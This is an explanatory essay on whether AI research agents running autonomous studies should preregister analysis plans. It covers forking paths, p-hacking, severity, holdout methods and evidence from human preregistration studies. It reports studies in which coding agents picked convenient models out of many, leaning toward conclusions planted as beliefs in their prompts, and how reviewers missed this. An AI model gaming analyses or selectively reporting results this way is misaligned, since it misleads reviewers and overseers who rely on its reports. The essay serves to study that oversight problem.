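# Preregistration as an oversight tool for AI agents running autonomous research

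## What preregistration is and why research agents raise the question

Preregistration is the practice of recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses in a dated, unalterable document before anyone knows the results. Readers can then compare the finished paper with the document to see which choices the researchers planned and which they made after looking at the data. Medical researchers began registering clinical trials decades ago, and psychologists and economists followed in the 2010s. The practice could now also apply to research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and write up studies with little or no human direction.

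In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI coding agents international survey data and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using the results so far to choose the next ten. It then picked one of the 100 models to report. Each run cost about $1.68. The researchers repeated the procedure on three other questions and sent reviewers a summary of each chosen analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field looked at 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them.

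The reports still contradicted one another. Miao and colleagues had given each agent a short statement of belief. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find the reverse. A reviewer who reads one respectable regression cannot tell whether the agent ran only that one or ran a hundred and picked the most convenient.

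### The arithmetic of many tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no true effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When no effect exists, a single test chosen beforehand will still produce a significant result 5% of the time, and such a result is called a false positive.

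In most studies, researchers can choose among several defensible ways of collecting, processing and analysing data, such as which people to exclude, which outcome to use and what to control for. This freedom is called analytic flexibility, and one complete set of choices is a specification. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* calculates that five decisions with five justifiable options each produce 5^5, or 3,125, specifications. Trying specifications until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one, is called p-hacking.

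If there is no true effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of k tests comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100 tests, which produce an average of five significant results to choose from.

Those figures are too high for an agent that fits 100 models to one dataset, because the models are not independent. They use data from the same people and often the same outcome, so a fluke that pushes one estimate up will push most of the others up too. A regression that controls for age usually gives nearly the same estimate as the same regression without age. If all 100 models were identical, the chance of a false positive would be 5%. The true figure lies between 5% and 99.4%, and calculating it requires knowing how strongly the results are correlated.

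In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulation to estimate how often a researcher with a little freedom would find a significant result when there was no real effect. They generated 15,000 random samples for each of several scenarios. The baseline was an experiment with two conditions and 20 observations in each.

| What the researcher leaves open | False positives at the 5% threshold |
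|---|---|
| Two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5), tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and dropping one, or none | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

In the top row, the three tests share data, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% rather than the 14.3% that three independent tests would give. The rate rises as the correlation between the two outcome measures falls. The bottom row is more worrying because four ordinary liberties, each fairly harmless alone, together make a false positive more likely than not.

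Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment. They reported that 20 undergraduates had listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, and that according to their birth dates the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). All of this was true, but the short version left out that the researchers had tested 34 students, played some of them a third song, and included ten other measures in the questionnaire. It also left out that they had checked for significance after every ten or so participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

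### Forking paths without fishing

P-hacking, as the Beatles study shows it, involves somebody trying several things. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can run exactly one test, in good faith, and still have a p-value that means little. Forking paths are the many analyses that someone could have run on the same data, whether or not anyone tried them. Gelman and Loken distinguish four ways of arriving at a test, where y stands for the data, T for the test and φ for the analytic choices:

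- There is only one possible test, T(y).
- The researcher picks one of many possible tests before seeing the data, and preregisters the choice: T(y; φ).
- The researcher looks at the data and then runs the one test that seems right for them: T(y; φ(y)).
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is fishing: T(y; φ_best(y)).

Researchers whom critics suspect of fishing tend to reply that they ran only one test and had their hypothesis beforehand. Gelman and Loken are willing to believe them. That reply rules out fishing, but it doesn't show that the researchers fixed their choices before seeing the data. A p-value measures how often a procedure would give such a result over many repetitions of the study, so it depends on what the researchers would have done with different data.

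Suppose a treatment has no effect on men or women. A researcher plots the results, sees a larger difference among the men, and tests only the men. If the difference had looked larger among the women, the researcher would have tested only the women. The single test is therefore significant whenever the larger of the two differences crosses the threshold, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A researcher who ran both tests and reported only the stronger result would have the same false-positive rate. Gelman's blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) answers the defence "I only did one comparison" in the same way, and adds that decisions about cleaning the data matter as much as decisions about the test.

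Gelman and Loken compare two papers on the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The other, on voting intentions, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. The clothing study reported an effect across all women, while the voting study reported opposite effects in single and married women. Each choice was defensible, and each team found a statistically significant result with the choices it made. Gelman and Loken argue that one broad hypothesis fits many different statistical results, so finding one of them is weak evidence, though they do not accuse either team of fishing for significance.

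The agents in the immigration experiment p-hacked by choosing one report out of 100 models. They also let each round's results shape the next round's models, so even the list of 100 depended on the data. An agent that looked at a table of averages and then fitted a single model would not be p-hacking, but it would still have a forking-paths problem, because the averages could have influenced its choice of model. These problems can arise even when the prompt doesn't plant a belief. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that newer agents largely resist prompts that push them towards a political conclusion. In its immigration test, however, the agent was still about 2.4 times as likely to select a particular analysis when that analysis gave a significant estimate.

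Miao and colleagues propose a companion to the p-value for this situation, the m-value, which is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The m-value is based on varying the analysis while the data stay fixed, whereas a p-value is based on hypothetical new data and a fixed analysis.

### What a preregistration contains and where it goes

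Preregistration addresses this problem by fixing φ before the data can influence it. Researchers do this mainly through an analysis plan, which sets out the data, variables, exclusions, models and tests they will use. A good plan also has a decision rule, which states the results that will count as support for the hypothesis. Analyses that test a hypothesis fixed in advance are confirmatory, while those that look for new hypotheses are exploratory. Researchers who preregister can still run exploratory analyses, but they can't present them as confirmatory.

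Preregistration forms vary in how much they require. AsPredicted, a website launched by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, has eight questions. Authors state whether they have already collected any data, then give the hypothesis, the key outcome measures, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rules for outliers and exclusions, the sample size, and anything else they want on record. The form does not explicitly require a decision rule. A small parapsychology registry at the University of Edinburgh, described by Wiseman and Watt (2026) in *Study preregistration*, is stricter. Researchers with a confirmatory study must say whether their tests are one- or two-sided, how they will exclude data and what evidence they will accept. The administrators review each plan and send almost all of them back for revision. Once testing starts, nobody can change or withdraw the plan.

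Most researchers file with a larger and more permissive registry. The Open Science Framework (OSF), run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, gives every registration a permanent identifier and offers templates for different disciplines. It has passed 100,000 registrations, according to the Center's *Surpassing 100000 registrations on OSF*. AsPredicted issues a one-page, time-stamped PDF that stays private until its authors release it. Privacy protects ideas from rivals, but readers cannot see plans that are never released, which matters more when an agent could write fifty of them in an afternoon.

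People often confuse preregistration with registered reports. A registered report is a paper whose plan is peer reviewed before the results exist. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal provisionally accepts the paper and will publish it whatever the results, so long as the authors follow the plan. An ordinary preregistration involves no such review or promise of publication. Gundersen, a computer scientist, surveyed the twenty top-ranked AI journals and found that none offered registered reports, although more than 250 other journals did. Much of the work of research agents so far is in machine learning, a field with little tradition of this kind.

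Trial registration is the medical version of preregistration, and in many places the law requires it. Its main purpose is to make a trial's existence public, so that a sponsor cannot hide a trial with unwelcome results. It can include less detail about the analysis than a preregistration does. *History, Policies, and Laws*, an official account of the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, lists a minimum set of 20 items that the World Health Organization set out in 2006. After a 2007 law expanded the US requirements, regulators were still considering whether to require sponsors to submit the full protocol.

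### A short history

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients, and only from the mid-1980s did they build them to counter the non-publication of null results, according to *Registered reports* by Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019). A 1997 US law required a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, and leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005. A 2007 law added penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Registered reports began in 1976, when the *European Journal of Parapsychology* started asking authors to submit their designs before collecting data, so that it could judge studies without knowing the outcomes. Mainstream psychologists took no notice until 2011, when a prestigious journal published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future, and *False-Positive Psychology* explained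 how such results could come about. Preregistered psychology studies appeared on the OSF in 2012, and the journal *Cortex* adopted registered reports in 2013. That same year, the American Economic Association and the research centre J-PAL opened a registry for randomised trials, which held over 7,400 registrations by its tenth anniversary, according to J-PAL's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT Registry*. AsPredicted followed in December 2015. In 2011 its founders had asked only that authors disclose what they did, but in 2018 they wrote that they had come to prefer preregistration because readers can verify it (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018).

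### From question to paper without a researcher

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, is an example of a research agent. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases. Given an area of machine learning, the system generates ideas, each with a proposed experimental plan, and discards those too close to existing papers. It then writes code and runs experiments, taking notes on each result to guide what it does next. In its more open-ended mode, it explores many versions of the code in a branching search, and the best-performing version at each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Finally, it writes the paper and reviews it. The team submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored above the average threshold for acceptance.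 That paper reported a negative result, so the system does not report only successes. However, people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

Google's ScientistTwo has selection more firmly built in. It starts from a published method and looks for a better one (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). It tries each idea on part of a benchmark, drops the failures, tunes the doubtful cases and scales up whatever beats the original. Once it has enough successes, it writes up the best one. If no idea succeeds within the permitted number of rounds, it stops without writing a paper. Its developers report that it improved on 86 of 107 published papers, so they do disclose the 21 failures in aggregate.

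Engineers routinely try many ideas and keep the best, and there is nothing wrong with that. But if a paper reports the same score that was used to pick the winner, the result is likely to look too good, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true one. Measuring the winner again on data that played no part in the choice fixes this. Readers need to know whether the reported score is the one used for selection or comes from a new measurement.

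The human version of preregistration is also harder to apply to agents because they often analyse existing data. Simmons and colleagues recommended preregistration to people who collect new data. People who analyse existing datasets cannot register before collection, and Simmons and colleagues advised them to disclose everything and check the result across many equally valid specifications. An agent often has the data file on its disk before it writes a plan, and the plan's date proves little if the agent could have opened the file first. This problem has led to interest in the frozen plan, an analysis plan that software locks before the agent may read the outcome data.

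This raises two oversight questions. The first is whether a research agent should have to commit to a plan before it runs its study. The second is whether a reviewer could detect a deviation, which is any difference between the plan and what the agent does or reports. A deviation is undisclosed if the paper does not mention it. A reviewer who has only the paper usually could not detect one. The reviewer would also need the plan, some proof of what the agent had seen when it wrote the plan, and probably the trace log, the step-by-step record of what the agent ran, saw and decided. The reviewers in the immigration experiment had a summary of one model out of a hundred.

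## The arguments for and against committing to an analysis in advance

Supporters of preregistration make two arguments for it. The first is that a fixed plan keeps the stated 5% chance of a false positive accurate. The second is that readers can use a dated plan to judge how hard a test was to pass, even if the researchers later changed the plan. The two arguments rest on different premises, some of which research agents satisfy much better than human researchers do, and others much worse.

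### A fixed plan keeps the error rate valid

Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, make the argument about error rates. It has four steps:

1. A p-value means what it appears to mean only if readers know how many tests the researchers ran or might have run.
2. Researchers who choose a test after seeing the data cannot give that number, because of forking paths.
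3. If researchers write the plan before anyone knows the results, the results cannot influence it, and anyone can count the tests in it.
4. If the researchers then follow the plan and correct for the number of tests, the false-positive rate is the one they state.

Researchers can wrongly claim to have predicted a result without acting in bad faith. Nosek and colleagues put much of the blame on hindsight bias, because researchers who see an outcome may sincerely misremember having predicted it.

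*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) accepts that choosing a test after seeing the data can invalidate a p-value, but denies that preregistration is the only remedy. Suppose a researcher compares two groups, sees which has the higher average, and runs a one-sided test in that direction. The test will give false positives 10% of the time instead of 5%. Registering the direction beforehand would prevent this, but so would raising the critical value from 1.645 to 1.96.

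Devezer and colleagues tested a version of this with a million simulated repetitions. A procedure with no plan, which took both its hypothesis and its reference distribution from the data, had the correct false-positive rate when properly adjusted. Without the adjustment, the rate doubled. A strictly preregistered test also had the wrong error rate when its plan assumed a normal distribution but the data came from a different one.

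So preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid p-value. But the adjustment works in this example because the researcher followed a simple, known rule, which was to test in the direction of the larger average. Most researchers couldn't state their own rule so exactly. Somebody who drops three participants because a plot looks odd can't calculate what to adjust for. Since researchers usually can't calculate the adjustment, preregistration is a practical substitute for it.

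### A visible plan lets readers judge the test

The argument about readers relies on severity, a concept from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo equates severity in a properly designed significance test with 1 − p, so a p-value of 0.04 gives a severity of 0.96. Suppose the researcher instead ran 20 independent tests and reported the smallest p-value, 0.04. If there were no real effects, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low would be 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%, so the severity falls to 0.44 even though the published p-value is the same.

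The psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued for some years that preregistration exists to let other people see when selection has made a test less severe. The paper alone does not reveal the selection, but a reader can find it by comparing the paper with the plan. Hardwicke and Wagenmakers (2023) write in *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* that preregistration reduces the risk of bias by encouraging decisions that don't depend on the outcome, and that it helps others assess the remaining risk and adjust their confidence.

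Unlike the argument about error rates, this one can still hold when the plan changes. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to test 100 infants but recruits only 60, and some of them fall asleep. The plan doesn't cover sleeping infants, so excluding them is a deviation, but if the researcher reports it, readers can consider whether the result depends on it. Lakens goes further in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) and argues that some deviations make a test more severe or a conclusion more valid, for instance when the plan contained a mistake.

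Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that readers of an adjustable plan can calculate severity no better than readers with no plan. Suppose a researcher registers a Student's t-test, finds that the two groups have unequal variances, and switches to Welch's t-test, which allows for that. The switch is sensible, but a researcher who is willing to switch whenever the data seem to require it would run an unknown number of different tests over many repetitions of the study. Without that number, readers can't calculate the false-positive rate.

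Rubin is right that the exact rate is unavailable, but I don't think readers need the exact rate.

If each of the two t-tests has a 5% false-positive rate, switching between them cannot raise the combined rate above 10%. The actual increase is much smaller because the tests usually agree. A reader who knows about the switch can also ask for both results. Rubin's objection is stronger against a plan that allows open-ended changes.

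With agents, a laboratory could actually run the many repetitions. It could give copies of an agent a thousand datasets with the outcomes shuffled, so that no effect exists, and let them deviate from their plans as they normally would. The share of copies that reported an effect would estimate the false-positive rate, deviations included. At $1.68 per run, the price in the immigration experiment, this would cost less than $2,000. The estimate would be wrong if the agent behaved differently on shuffled data, but nobody can run even an imperfect version of this check on a human research team.

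Severity also explains why a large search can be harmless. Mayo gives the example of searching a whole DNA database for a criminal's profile. If the chance of a false match is one in a billion, searching a million profiles gives a 0.1% chance of accusing an innocent person, whereas a million tests at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false matches. Likewise, an agent that tries 100 models and finds a p-value of one in a million has good evidence against chance, whether or not it had a plan.

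### Where the premises fail

Both arguments hold only if nobody knows the results when the researchers write the plan, the plan is specific, and readers can see every plan. The argument about readers also requires somebody to check.

Researchers can have some knowledge of the results without having looked at the variables they plan to test. Nosek and colleagues describe a political scientist who registers a test of whether religious people volunteer more, using an existing dataset. She has never looked at either variable, but she has seen in the same data that political ideology is related to charitable giving. Since ideology tends to be related to religiosity, and giving to volunteering, she already has a fair idea of the answer. Lakens and colleagues, whose definition Mayo quotes, count a plan as a preregistration only if the researchers can demonstrate that they wrote it without access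 to the data. An agent with the data file in its workspace would fail this standard. Even if the agent had never opened the file, its language model might have been trained on papers about the same dataset.

Vague plans leave the choice of test open. A researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health" and measures five outcomes can decide afterwards which one mattered. If the outcomes are independent and the treatment does nothing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a standard under which a plan describes every step, allows only one interpretation of each, and rules out any other steps. Human researchers struggle to meet it because they can't register choices they haven't noticed. Maziarz reports that observers of a Dutch clinical trial saw the team make some decisions without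 considering any alternatives.

Agents have an advantage here because they can register the analysis as working code. Rubin notes that methodologists have already proposed that human researchers register code that analyses the data and evaluates the result. The prediction should also be specific. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, a successful claim has more inferential value if it named a range of effect sizes than if it was less specific. But registering code does not guarantee a good plan. Nosek and colleagues point out that someone could register a plan to try a sequence of exclusion rules and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. Readers could easily spot this, but the p-value would still be invalid.

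Nosek and colleagues do not count AsPredicted as a registry, because its users can release only the plans that suit them. Checking matters less for the error rate, since scrupulous researchers could keep a plan private, follow it, and still have a valid p-value. But readers learn nothing from a plan that nobody opens, and agents can write plans much faster than people can read them.

### Choosing a plan that will give the wanted answer

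Researchers can satisfy all of these premises and still steer the result. Maziarz calls it pre-hacking when researchers register a design or analysis because it is likely to give a publishable answer. Experienced researchers often know how a choice will affect the estimate. For example, ordinary least squares gives more weight to outliers than a method based on absolute deviations, so a researcher who suspects that the effect is largest among the outliers can register least squares and expect a larger estimate. A company testing an old antihistamine can compare it with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that also causes a dry mouth. The drug might show a smaller benefit against the dry-mouth placebo, because more control patients would believe they had taken the drug.

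Maziarz accepts that an ideal preregistration makes the p-value accurate. If researchers got their knowledge from the data they are about to test, the p-value is wrong, as it would be after any other peek at the data. When the knowledge comes from earlier studies, the p-value is right but the conclusion may be too broad. For example, the antihistamine did beat a sugar pill, but some of the benefit may have come from patients guessing which pill they had.

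Pre-hacking is also hard to distinguish from good design. Maziarz cites trials of the cancer drug trastuzumab that enrolled only patients with a particular biomarker and reported large effects. A later trial in patients without the biomarker found no significant benefit. Enrolling the patients most likely to respond was good design, as long as doctors did not then prescribe the drug to all patients.

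An agent could pre-hack without any experience of the field by trying thousands of designs overnight on a similar public dataset and registering the one with the strongest result. Tuning a design this way and then testing it on new data would be legitimate. But a reader who wants to know whether the effect holds more generally needs to know how many designs failed during tuning, and a plan written afterwards need not mention them. The trace log would therefore have to cover the tuning as well as the study.

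### Theory, exploration and incentives

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. According to Maziarz, Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on the correct use of significance tests. Rubin makes a related argument using Karl Popper's definition of severity. Popper divides the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If the first probability is 90% and the second is 10%, the ratio is 9, whatever else the researchers tried. On this view, other scientists can evaluate a test by examining the theory and its rivals, without knowing when the researchers thought of the theory.

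But the ratio depends on how one describes the evidence. If a hypothesis is false, "this test was significant" has a probability of 5%, while "at least one of 20 independent tests was significant" has a probability of 64%. Critics who don't know about the other 19 tests will use the wrong description. The critics are right, though, that a plan cannot fix a bad theory or model. Devezer and colleagues warn that registering an invalid procedure only adds "a superficial veneer of rigor".

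Statisticians disagree more fundamentally about whether error rates should matter at all once the data are in. Many Bayesian statisticians accept the likelihood principle, under which the data provide the same evidence whether the researchers planned to stop at 50 observations or stopped when they liked the result. Mayo sees a tension between accepting this principle and calling for preregistration, because every extra look at the data raises the chance of being misled. Stopping early hides nothing from a Bayesian reader if the researcher publishes every observation, but the principle does not excuse selective reporting, such as an agent reporting only one of the 100 models it ran.

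Others worry that plans discourage exploration. Nosek and colleagues reply that preregistration still permits exploration if it is labelled, but that a purely exploratory paper should contain no p-values. When experiments are quick, they suggest treating the first run as exploratory and using its design and analysis script as the plan for a second. This suits agents in machine learning, where repeating an experiment with new random seeds often requires only computing time. In *Preregistration of exploratory research*, Dirnagl (2020) argues that preregistration would be useful in discovery research with only slight modifications. Writing plans also takes agents almost no time, though it is a real burden for people.

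The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Maziarz argues that journals reward novelty, so once a positive result is published, a contradictory one becomes easier to publish. Teams therefore have a reason to register designs that differ from existing ones, and a field can accumulate preregistered studies that contradict one another. Ordinary preregistration doesn't weaken this incentive, but registered reports do, because the journal accepts the paper before the results exist. The incentive still applies when agents do the research, because the people who run them have careers to advance and can choose which papers to submit.

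### Twenty honest agents

Suppose a company wants to show that a change to its training method makes models more accurate, when in fact the change does nothing. It launches 20 copies of a research agent. Each registers a detailed plan, runs a new experiment, follows the plan exactly and writes an honest paper. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance that at least one paper reports an improvement is again 64%. If any do, the company submits one of them with its plan and keeps the other 19 papers private. A reviewer who compares the submitted paper with its plan will find no deviation.

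The next table shows how much evidence such a paper provides to a reader who knows how many agents the company ran but sees only one success. It assumes that the experiments are independent and that each has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The reader should multiply the odds that the improvement is real by the number in the last column.

| Agents | Chance of at least one false positive | Multiply the odds by |
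|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.01 |

With 20 agents, the successful paper provides almost no evidence. A reader who didn't know about the other 19 agents would overestimate the strength of its evidence tenfold. The chance of a false positive would be lower if the agents shared one dataset.

The same 20 experiments would be excellent evidence if the company published all of them. A useless change would produce about one success in 20, and a real improvement about 16. Nosek and colleagues describe a human laboratory whose risky experiments succeed once in every 20 tries, and argue that preregistering each one does not help unless the laboratory reports them all. People may take years to run 20 experiments, and their colleagues would probably notice if 19 went unreported. A company with enough computing power could run its 20 agents in parallel.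 If it ran 59 agents to test a useless change, it would have a 95% chance of at least one false success.

If the 20 agents had tested 20 different hypotheses, Rubin would object that the error rate for the reported hypothesis is still 5%, because tests of the other hypotheses have no logical bearing on it. Both figures are correct. The 5% is the chance that a test of one particular false hypothesis gives a false positive, and the 64% is the chance that the company has at least one false positive to submit. An overseer who sees only what the company submits should worry about the 64%. To calculate it, the overseer needs a record of every agent the company launched, which no single agent's plan or trace log can provide.

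### Other ways to control error

If the number of tests is known, the simplest remedy is to set a stricter significance threshold for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 20 agents running one test each would need p-values below 0.0025 instead of 0.05, and the chance of any false positive would be at most 5%. But a test that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold has about a 41% chance at the stricter one. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap heavily, as an agent's 100 regressions on one dataset do.

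Holding out part of a dataset allows free exploration of the rest. Nosek and colleagues describe splitting a dataset in two, exploring one half, registering the hypotheses that emerge, and then testing them on the other half. Because the final test uses only half the data, the 80% chance of detection falls to about 51% for a single hypothesis. That is still higher than the chance when correcting for 20 tests on the full dataset, provided that the exploration picked the right hypothesis.

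An agent that checks its score on the hold-out half, adjusts the analysis and checks again will gradually fit the analysis to that half too. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which analysts never see the hold-out data and instead send each question to an algorithm, which compares the answers from the two halves. If the answers are close, the algorithm returns the one from the exploration half, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the hold-out half. If they differ, it returns the hold-out answer with random noise added. After a set number of disagreements, it stops answering. The method suits agents because they ask many questions, but it requires a system that keeps them from opening the hold-out file.

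In a blind analysis, researchers work on data that somebody has scrambled to hide the outcome. They can still see each variable's distribution, so they can handle outliers and choose a model before anyone restores the real values. Rubin's researcher could have discovered the unequal variances this way without learning which group did better, provided that the scrambling preserved each group's variance. Nosek and colleagues caution that some datasets are difficult to blind. Blinding would fail if an AI agent could find the original file.

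Sequential methods let researchers check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built such a method into POPPER, a system in which AI agents design and run a series of experiments that might falsify a hypothesis. It uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when there is no effect. A common way to convert a p-value to an e-value is to calculate 1/(2√p). P-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.64 become e-values of 5, 2.5, about 2.2 and about 0.6.

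The researcher multiplies the e-values together and declares a finding if the product reaches 20. The first three experiments would give 28, which is enough. The product behaves like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps reinvesting in fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long they play. An agent can therefore decide after each experiment whether to run another, instead of fixing the number in advance, and still keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

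The guarantee fails if the agent leaves a disappointing experiment out of the product. It also fails if 20 copies each run their own series and the operator reports only a series whose product reaches 20, since the chance of a false finding could then be as high as 64%. An operator who discloses all 20 series can average their products, and the average is also a valid measure of evidence. If 19 of the products had fallen close to zero, the remaining one would need to reach about 400 to bring the average to 20.

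## Comparisons of preregistered and other human studies

If preregistration stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the answer they want, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects than other studies. A positive result is one that supports the researchers' hypothesis, usually with a p-value below 0.05. Researchers have looked for this difference in medicine, psychology, economics, neuroscience and parapsychology. Some found a very large difference and others found none.

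None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister. The preregistered studies therefore differ from the others in several ways, and any of these differences could have caused a drop in positive results.

### Heart trials before and after the registry opened

The steepest drop in positive results comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is designed to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. The investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of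 the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration stopped investigators from picking the primary outcome after seeing the results. Their one good piece of evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome.

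Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, probably explains little of the drop, because researchers publish most trials of this size whatever they find. Kaplan and Irvin also found that the later trials were no more likely to compare new drugs with effective old ones, which would have made a benefit harder to show. About 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

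But all of the later trials in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

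Eighteen of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, according to Kaplan and Irvin's start dates. Registration can hardly have shaped the design of those trials, and at most it limited what the investigators could report at the end.

Total mortality provides a rough check because investigators have little freedom in how they count deaths. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in total mortality, and at most one of the later trials did. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), but it is in the same direction as the main result, so the treatments themselves may have become less likely to beat the alternative.

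Other comparisons of clinical trials have had mixed results. Wiseman and Watt cite one that found no difference in outcomes between registered and unregistered trials, and two that found larger effects in unregistered trials. One of those two was in orthodontics.

### Five comparisons in psychology

Most of the comparisons in psychology use papers from roughly the same years, which removes much of the problem with dates. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that used the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a variant of it. It coded only the first hypothesis in each paper. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), a doctoral thesis, matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers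 from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and coded every hypothesis.

The other three comparisons include ordinary preregistrations. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared 93 preregistered studies with 900 others drawn at random from 90 journals. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 others that appeared in the same year and cited many of the same sources. It also summarises a comparison by Toth and colleagues, who drew their non-preregistered studies from the same papers or the same journals as the preregistered ones.

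| Comparison | Preregistered studies included | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony | Registered reports only | 46% | 78% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds, few registered reports | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

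O'Mahony's figures include hypotheses that received partial support. With full support only, they are 35% and 62%.

The gap is widest where all the preregistered studies are registered reports, and it disappears where none are. One would expect this if publication bias causes much of the gap, because journals publish registered reports whatever the results.

Publication bias alone could produce the whole 52-point gap that Scheel and colleagues found. Suppose that psychologists outside registered reports never p-hack and that 44% of their hypotheses are supported, as in the registered reports. If journals published every positive result but only one in 30 negative ones, 96% of published results would be positive. P-hacking would also raise this percentage, so nobody can tell the two apart by counting published results.

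The 96% figure shows that something is wrong with the ordinary literature. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, 96% of the tests could come out positive only if the studies had an average power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 96%. Psychologists often use samples too small to come close to that. The 44% in registered reports is much easier to believe, because with 80% power it would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true.

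Registered reports differ from ordinary papers in other ways too. Reviewers can improve the design before the study starts. Many registered reports are replications, and researchers may choose to replicate findings they already doubt. According to the preprint of Scheel and colleagues' paper, the share of positive results in registered reports rose only from 44% to 50% when they excluded direct replications. Replications therefore account for little of the gap. Scheel and colleagues did not directly test whether registered reports reduce bias.

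O'Mahony mainly criticized the earlier comparison by Scheel and colleagues for not matching ordinary papers to the registered reports by journal or topic. In the matched sample, 78% of results in ordinary papers were positive, down from 96% in the earlier comparison. Some of that fall probably comes from counting every hypothesis instead of only the first, since authors tend to lead with the hypothesis that worked. The gap between ordinary papers and registered reports was still 32 points.

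### Smaller effects, or just larger samples?

Schäfer and Schwarz mainly compared the sizes of effects. They converted as many results as they could into correlation coefficients, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one (ignoring the sign). The median was 0.36 in ordinary studies and 0.16 in preregistered ones. They concluded that published effects are about twice as large as the real ones.

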